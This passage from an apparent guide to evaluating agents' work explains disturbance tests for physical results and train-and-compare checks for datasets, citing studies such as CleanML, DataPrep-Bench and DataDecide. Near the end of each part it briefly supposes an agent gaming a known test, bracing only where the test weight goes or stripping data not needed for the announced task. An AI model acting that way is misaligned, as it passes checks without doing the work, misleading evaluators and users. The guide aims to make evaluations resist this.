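| 2.0 newtons | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 newtons | 0.1% | 16% |

If a falling stack could injure someone, the evaluator might use a push of 2.5 newtons and accept that it will knock over some sound stacks. In practice, the evaluator has to measure the two groups' strengths in a pilot study. The evaluator can increase the push on a few spare stacks until they fall, as BuildArena does with its bridges, and then choose a single push for the main test.

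Pipeline engineers faced the same choice. US rules generally limit the stress in a liquid pipeline to 72% of the steel's yield strength, the point at which it begins to deform permanently. Testing a pipeline at 125% of its maximum operating pressure raises that limit to 90% of yield strength (1.25 × 72%). According to the 1970 rule published by PHMSA, 125% was chosen to avoid requiring test pressures that would exceed this 90% level. The regulator also states that 125% is the lowest level research has shown to be adequate.

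The duration of a disturbance matters as well as its strength. PHMSA's *Fact Sheet* describes an optional "spike" test for pipes that may contain hidden cracks, which holds the pipe at 139% of its maximum operating pressure for about half an hour. In a pipe already at the 72% limit, this pressure brings the steel to its yield strength. The spike makes larger cracks fail, while the longer hold at a lower pressure gives leaks time to appear.

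The evaluator should tell the agent in advance what kinds of disturbance the result has to withstand, since that is part of the task. The evaluator can keep the exact direction, timing and strength secret until the work is finished.

### What disturbance tests cost

A disturbance test adds little time to a robot evaluation. GRASPA's five movements take about 10 seconds, and ARMFUL's five swings take less than 5 seconds. In simulation, generating and stress-testing the entire ARMFUL dataset took about three and a half days on one GPU. On physical robots, resetting the scene and replacing broken objects is usually a bigger burden than running the test.

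Tests on buildings need much more equipment. Adding 3.75 kilopascals to a 6-by-6-metre floor area takes 135 kilonewtons, or nearly 14 tonnes of water, sand or blocks. The load and recovery periods alone take two days. Hydraulic jacks are faster, but they need something to push against, as the American Concrete Institute notes in a comparison of the two methods.

Testing a pipeline in service means interrupting deliveries and replacing the contents with water. Any leak requires a repair and a new test. Operators could test with air or another gas instead, but compressed gas stores far more energy, so a rupture could endanger the people running the test. PHMSA reports that operators rarely test with gas in systems above 100 pounds per square inch.

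A disturbance can also weaken sound work. High pressure may enlarge a crack without bursting the pipe, which can later fail at a lower pressure, an effect engineers call a pressure reversal. Inspecting the result afterwards can reveal some of this damage, as the second sag measurement does for concrete. Cheaper checks that can't cause damage should come first, so that only results that pass them undergo the disturbance.

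If the agent can make many copies, the evaluator can test some to destruction and deliver the rest. This works only when the copies are very similar, and detecting rare faults requires testing many of them. If ten copies are tested and all survive, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than 26%.

### Weaknesses that a disturbance can miss

A push in the wrong direction may not reveal that a placement is fragile. If someone pushes the overhanging block away from the table's edge, it tips about its other bottom edge, which takes 2.5 newtons, the same as for the safe block. Four separate pushes of 1 newton, from the front, the back and both sides, would expose the problem. In ARMFUL, the pull is always in the same direction relative to the arm, so a grasp could pass the test and still let the object slide out in another direction.

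The frequency of a shake matters for similar reasons. If an object naturally rocks three times a second and has a damping ratio of 0.05, shaking at that frequency would make it rock about ten times as far as the surface beneath it. At ARMFUL's 1.1 swings per second, it would move only about 1.2 times as far as the surface. An evaluator who doesn't know the object's natural frequency can sweep slowly through the range of frequencies the object will meet in use.

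Short tests are also poor at detecting fatigue, in which repeated loads well below the breaking point gradually enlarge a crack. A shelf can hold twice its normal load for a day and still fail after 100,000 ordinary uses. Even without gradual damage, a few repetitions are weak evidence of reliability. A grasp that passed all five ARMFUL trials held through 25 swings. If each swing had the same independent chance of dislodging the object, this result would rule out only chances above about 11% per swing, at 95% confidence.

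A brief push can't test for damage that develops slowly, such as rust, rot or ageing glue. Engineers sometimes speed up these processes with heat, moisture or repeated loading, but then they have to show that the accelerated damage resembles what happens in normal use. Without that evidence, it is safer to inspect the result again later.

An agent that knows the exact disturbance can prepare for that alone, for example by bracing a shelf where the test weight will go and leaving the rest weak. ARMFUL has a milder form of this risk, because its final evaluation uses the same shake and pull used to select the training grasps. Testing with a different pull would show whether the grasps are firm in general. An evaluator can also secretly vary the disturbance within the announced range, much as OWE-Bench's aircraft task hides the wind conditions, but physical tests usually allow only a few variations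 on each object.

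## Testing data by using it

In a downstream-use check, the evaluator trains two models of the same kind, one on the candidate data and one on a baseline version, then compares them on test data the evaluator trusts.

### How the check works

The evaluator first chooses a task that resembles the intended use, a scoring rule, and a learner (the procedure that turns data into a model). These stay fixed, so any change in the score beyond the normal randomness of training must come from the data. *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 competition of this kind, in which entrants tried to improve a model's performance by changing only its training data.

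The right baseline depends on what the agent did. If it cleaned a dataset, the baseline is the uncleaned version. If it replaced real records with synthetic ones, the baseline is the real records. If it produced extra data, the baseline is the existing data alone. In that case, a second baseline that adds the same amount of ordinary data helps separate the value of what the agent produced from the value of having more data.

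The test data should be real cases with verified answers, hidden from the agent as in any private holdout. The evaluator must also test both models on the same cases. If the evaluator cleans the test set for only one model, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the training data.

### Why tidy data can still be damaged

Surface measures count things like missing entries, duplicate rows and invalid formats. They are quick and often useful, but a repair can satisfy all of them while destroying information.

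Suppose a dataset lists the heights and weights of many adults. The standard deviation is 10 cm for height and 15 kg for weight, and the correlation between the two is 0.6. Then 30% of the heights go missing at random, regardless of anyone's height or weight, and an agent fills every gap with the average height. The table now has no empty cells, every height is plausible, and the average height is still right.

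The filled heights all sit exactly at the average, so they add nothing to the variance, which falls to 70% of its old value. The covariance of height and weight also falls to 70%, from 90 to 63. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it becomes

63 / (√70 × 15) ≈ 0.50.

The slope of a simple regression that predicts weight from height is the covariance divided by the variance of height. Both have shrunk by the same factor, so the slope is

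63 / 70 = 0.9 kg per cm,

exactly what it was before. A check that uses only this slope therefore passes the damaged data.

Other uses of the data would reveal the damage. Height explains 25% of the variation in weight, down from 36%. The slope of a regression predicting height from weight falls from 0.40 to 0.28 cm per kg. A count of adults taller than 190 cm would be about 30% too low.

Adding a second predictor biases even the original slope. Suppose that shoe size has a correlation of 0.5 with height and doesn't help predict weight once height is known. With complete data, a regression on both gives shoe size a slope of zero. With the filled data, the height slope drops to about 0.82 kg per cm and shoe size appears to matter, because it now carries information about the heights that the agent erased. The evaluator has to choose a task that the data's possible faults would affect.

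### When cleaning helps, hurts or does nothing

In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of check to automatic data cleaning, using 14 datasets, five types of error and seven standard learners. For each combination, they split the data at random into training and test sets 20 times, scored the dirty and cleaned versions, and tested whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. They also corrected for the large number of tests.

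| Type of error | Cleaning helped | No clear difference | Cleaning hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent names | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |

The missing-value figures compare filling the gaps with deleting the incomplete rows. The other figures in the table combine experiments that cleaned the training data with experiments that cleaned the test data.

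Removing duplicates hurt performance twice as often as it helped. The detection programs flagged many records that weren't duplicates, and deleting them removed useful examples. The more aggressive of the two programs hurt performance in 34% of its comparisons, compared with 11% for the simpler one, which only looked for repeated values in fields that should be unique. The aggressive program would have looked better on a surface measure, since it left fewer apparent duplicates.

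Sophisticated repairs had no clear advantage over simple ones. Filling gaps with the mean, despite the damage described above, beat deleting incomplete rows in about half of the comparisons, presumably because deletion also discards the row's other values. HoloClean, a statistical system that infers the most likely value for each gap, beat deletion in 38%.

The effect of cleaning depended far more on the dataset than on the learning algorithm. Filling in missing values helped in 86% of the comparisons on US census data but made no clear difference in 88% of those on Airbnb listings. The researchers created most of the wrong labels in the study by flipping 5% of the labels in some or all classes. On the clothing dataset, the only one with real labelling mistakes, automatic correction made results worse in 9 of 14 comparisons, and labels corrected by hand gave better results than the best automatic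 method. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a cleaning method that worked on one dataset will work on the next.

### Testing synthetic data on real cases

Synthetic data are hard to judge by eye, particularly hospital measurements, which look like noise to most people. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, proposed a check called "train on synthetic, test on real". The evaluator splits the real data in two, trains the generator on one part, and uses it to produce labelled synthetic records. The evaluator then trains a classifier on those records alone and tests it on the other part of the real data.

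The researchers tried this on images of handwritten digits, which their generator produced one row at a time. A classifier trained on real digits got 99.1% of the real test digits right, and one trained on synthetic digits got 97.5%. The synthetic data were clearly usable, though training on them nearly tripled the error rate. The researchers also report only a minor loss of performance for an early-warning system based on data from 17,000 intensive-care patients.

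The reverse test, training on real data and testing on synthetic, gave 98.8% on the digits, but it misses a common fault, in which a generator produces good examples with almost no variety. If the generator drew one perfect version of each digit over and over, a classifier trained on real digits would recognise them all. The original test would catch the problem, because a classifier trained on only those ten drawings would do badly on real handwriting.

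Neither test detects copying, which requires a separate privacy check. If a generator reproduced its training patients' records, its output would do as well as real data, although hospitals want synthetic records largely to avoid sharing real ones.

Later researchers have used the test with more realistic tasks. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022) applies it with a classifier designed for clinical records with missing measurements, and scores both models it compares on the same held-out real patients.

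Researchers now apply a similar check to training data that language models write. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, July 2026) compared 12 methods of turning the same raw material, mostly textbooks, into question-and-answer pairs. Two of the methods were fixed workflows, three prompted a language model directly, and seven used AI agents that could work through the material in stages. The researchers then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each resulting dataset together with Dolly-15k, a general set of instructions and answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on existing benchmarks in six subjects and compared each with the same model fine-tuned on Dolly-15k alone.

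| Subject | Qwen baseline score | Datasets that beat it | Llama baseline score | Datasets that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 77.7 | 5 of 12 | 67.1 | 0 of 12 |
| Maths | 23.6 | 5 of 12 | 11.7 | 0 of 12 |
| Science | 27.9 | 0 of 12 | 13.2 | 0 of 12 |
| Medicine | 36.3 | 3 of 12 | 20.4 | 12 of 12 |
| Finance | 57.8 | 2 of 12 | 15.1 | 12 of 12 |
| Law | 74.5 | 7 of 12 | 69.5 | 12 of 12 |

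Adding the new data lowered the score in 84 of the 144 combinations. Every general-knowledge dataset lowered Llama's score by at least 14 points. But the same finance datasets that mostly lowered Qwen's score raised Llama's by 12 to 21 points, so a dataset's value depends on the model trained on it.

Some of these changes probably have little to do with knowledge. The medical benchmark MedMCQA offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The Llama baseline scored 17%, and one of the datasets lowered Qwen's score from 27% to 6%. Models that score below chance are usually failing to answer in the expected form, and new data can fix or cause this problem without teaching any medicine. Liang and colleagues also suggest that some datasets did well because their long, case-style answers happened to suit the benchmarks.

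The researchers let each method determine how much data to produce, and the datasets ranged from 249 pairs to more than 350,000. This matches how people use such tools, but it means the scores reflect both the quality and the quantity of the data. Larger datasets did not reliably produce better scores. Qwen's best medical score came from a dataset of 465 pairs, while one with about 253,000 pairs left the model below the baseline.

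### How much training the check needs

DataPrep-Bench required a separate fine-tuning run for each model on each dataset, a total of 144 runs plus the baselines, on a cluster of eight GPUs. CleanML's learners were much smaller, but comparing a single cleaning method across seven learners and 20 splits still takes 280 training runs, not counting any tuning.

A measure that predicted the result without training would save most of this. Liang and colleagues tested 18 such measures on pools of public datasets, by fine-tuning three models on each dataset and correlating the measure with the resulting scores. The best overall was their own, which compares a candidate dataset with a reference dataset on the same subject. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a function k gives the similarity of any two lists. If x and x′ are random texts from the candidate and y and y′ are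 random texts from the reference, the squared distance between the datasets is

average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The measure is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as texts from different datasets become less alike than texts from the same one. It took about five minutes to compute per dataset. Its average correlation with the fine-tuned models' scores was 0.86 in maths, 0.77 in medicine, 0.72 in science and 0.68 in general knowledge, but it was much weaker in law and finance. Measuring the variety of short word sequences took about one second and predicted almost nothing in maths, science or general knowledge. Several measures also correlated positively with scores for some subjects or models and negatively for others, so relying on them would sometimes have meant choosing the worse data.

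Even the strong correlations need caution. The science pool had nine datasets, and a correlation of 0.72 from nine points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.94. Each pool also mixed datasets on its subject with datasets on other topics. A measure could score well by separating maths problems from general chat, which wouldn't help someone choose between two sets of maths problems.

A simple count can help predict how well a dataset will train a model if it measures the right property. Feuer and Hegde (2023), in *Exploring Dataset-Scale Indicators of Data Quality*, trained image classifiers on datasets with 100 object classes. The number of very small classes predicted accuracy, but the share of images in the most common classes did not. Two of their datasets had just over 100,000 images each and were almost equally unbalanced. Training on the one with no small classes gave 79.3% accuracy,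 while training on the one in which nine classes had fewer than 100 images gave 73.4%.

Another way to save compute is to train small models on each dataset and assume that the one that produces the best small model will also produce the best full-size model. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often that assumption holds. They trained 1,050 language models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which collection gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by its average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

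Comparisons using models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two data collections about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 25 collections there are 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices were wrong. The errors were presumably mostly between collections of similar quality, where choosing the worse one does little harm. None of the eight more elaborate methods tested, which extrapolate the trend across several model sizes, gave better decisions for the same computing power.

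The computing power needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training text. The amount of text was proportional to the number of parameters, so the computing power grows with the square of model size. A model with 150 million parameters needs about 2% as much as one with a billion. Testing all 25 collections at the smaller size therefore takes a little over half the computing power of one full-size run, instead of 25 full-size runs. An evaluator could use some of the computing power saved to train full-size models on the best few collections.

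How well this works depends on the benchmark. Small models predicted the results on easy science questions with very little computing power, but they were almost useless for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They solve too few programming problems for the number of correct solutions to show which collection is better, but comparing the probabilities they assign to the correct solutions identified the better collection about 80% of the time. The same change did not help with maths problems. The target models were small by current standards, so the study doesn't show how well the rankings would carry over to the largest models.

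Variation between random seeds limits what any of these comparisons can detect. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores at full size could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. With that much variation and three runs per dataset, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of less than about 3 points would be inconclusive. Liang and colleagues give no such estimate for DataPrep-Bench, and many of the smaller gains and losses there may be due to chance. Repeating the full comparison takes a lot of computing, since the DataDecide models took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 94 years on one chip.

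### When the test data are dirty

Everything so far assumes that the test data is trustworthy, but test sets often have faults. In *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) cite an audit of ten widely used benchmarks, which found that an average of 3.4% of test labels were wrong. They built SelfClean, a program that learns which images in a collection resemble each other and flags irrelevant images, near duplicates and probable labelling errors.

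To see how much these faults matter, they removed the flagged images from the test set and then from the training set as well. The table shows the typical change in F1 score over 100 random splits for a classifier that labels each image by finding the most similar training images.

| Image collection | Cleaning the test set (points) | Then cleaning the training set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | −4.1 | +0.1 |
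| DDI (skin conditions) | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-1k (everyday objects) | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Food-101N (food) | +0.1 | +0.1 |

In every row, cleaning the test set changed the score at least as much as cleaning the training set. The largest change came from Fitzpatrick17k, where the program estimated that near duplicates made up about 15% of the collection. When near duplicates appear in both the training and test sets, this classifier can look up the answer, so removing them from the test set removed easy cases. Someone who cleaned both sets at once and saw only the 4-point fall might conclude that cleaning had damaged the data, when in fact the old score had been too high.

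CleanML shows a similar pattern for wrong labels. Correcting them in the test data raised the score in 75% of comparisons, compared with only 19% for correcting them in the training data. Li and colleagues explain that a wrong test label directly changes the score by marking a right answer wrong, while a wrong training label affects it only through what the model learns. Most of the apparent benefit of correcting labels in that study therefore came from measuring the same model more accurately.

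Random errors in the test labels do limited damage to a comparison. If 5% of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, the measured gap between two models shrinks by a tenth, but on average the better model still wins. Errors that follow the same pattern in the training and test data are much worse. Suppose the person who labelled 1,000 skin photos for the test called 50 small melanomas harmless, and made the same mistake throughout the training data. A model that learned the mistake could score 100%, while a model trained on corrected labels could be right about every patient and score only 95%, so the check would reject the better dataset. Detecting this requires labels obtained in another way, such as from biopsies.

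Cleaning the test set is risky because an evaluator may remove hard cases along with faulty ones, which would inflate every model's score. Gröger and colleagues recommend having a person confirm each suspected problem in the test set, leaving the labels unchanged at this stage, and reporting how many problems of each kind were found.

### What using the data can miss

A model's average score can rise while its accuracy falls for one group of people. Suppose the test set has 900 patients from one group and 100 from another, and the baseline model is correct for 80% of each. Training on a cleaned dataset raises accuracy to 82% for the large group and lowers it to 70% for the small one. The model now gets 18 more patients right in the large group and 10 fewer in the small one, so overall accuracy rises from 80% to 80.8% and the dataset passes a test based only on the average.

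Cleaning can easily cause this kind of harm. If 10% of the larger group's records and half of the smaller group's have a gap, deleting incomplete records cuts the smaller group's share of the data from 10% to under 6%. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) describes how discarding or altering incomplete rows can bias a sample like this. Filling the gaps with the overall average can also cause harm, because that average mostly reflects the larger group. *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Khan and colleagues, 2024) examined common automatic methods on five datasets, with groups defined by sex, race and age, and found that cleaning can make predictions less fair. Detecting this requires a separate score for each group, with enough test cases in each for the score to be reliable. If a model is 80% accurate on a group of 100 patients, the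 standard error of that score is 4 percentage points.

Some learners tolerate errors that would badly affect others. In CleanML, cleaning outliers helped in 52% of comparisons for a learner that relies on distances between records, because one extreme value can change which records count as close. It helped in only 12% for AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules. An evaluator who used AdaBoost alone might approve data full of outliers for a user whose method is sensitive to them. If the evaluator knows which learner people will use, that is the one to test with. Otherwise it is safer to try several, including one that is sensitive to the suspected fault.

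Leaked answers can make a poor dataset look valuable. Suppose a candidate dataset contains close copies of 15% of the test photos, which the trained classifier gets right, and that its accuracy on the rest is 60%. Its score will be

0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 60% = 66%,

which is 6 points better than an equally useful dataset without the copies. The evaluator can search the candidate data for near matches to the test cases before training. This is harder for text, where a paraphrase or translation can reveal an answer without sharing many words with the question.

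A downstream-use check also covers only the uses the evaluator tried. An agent that knows the task might drop every column that doesn't help to predict weight, leaving the dataset useless for studying anything else. If other people will use the data for their own purposes, the evaluator can keep a second task secret until the agent has handed in the dataset, and require the dataset to pass both.
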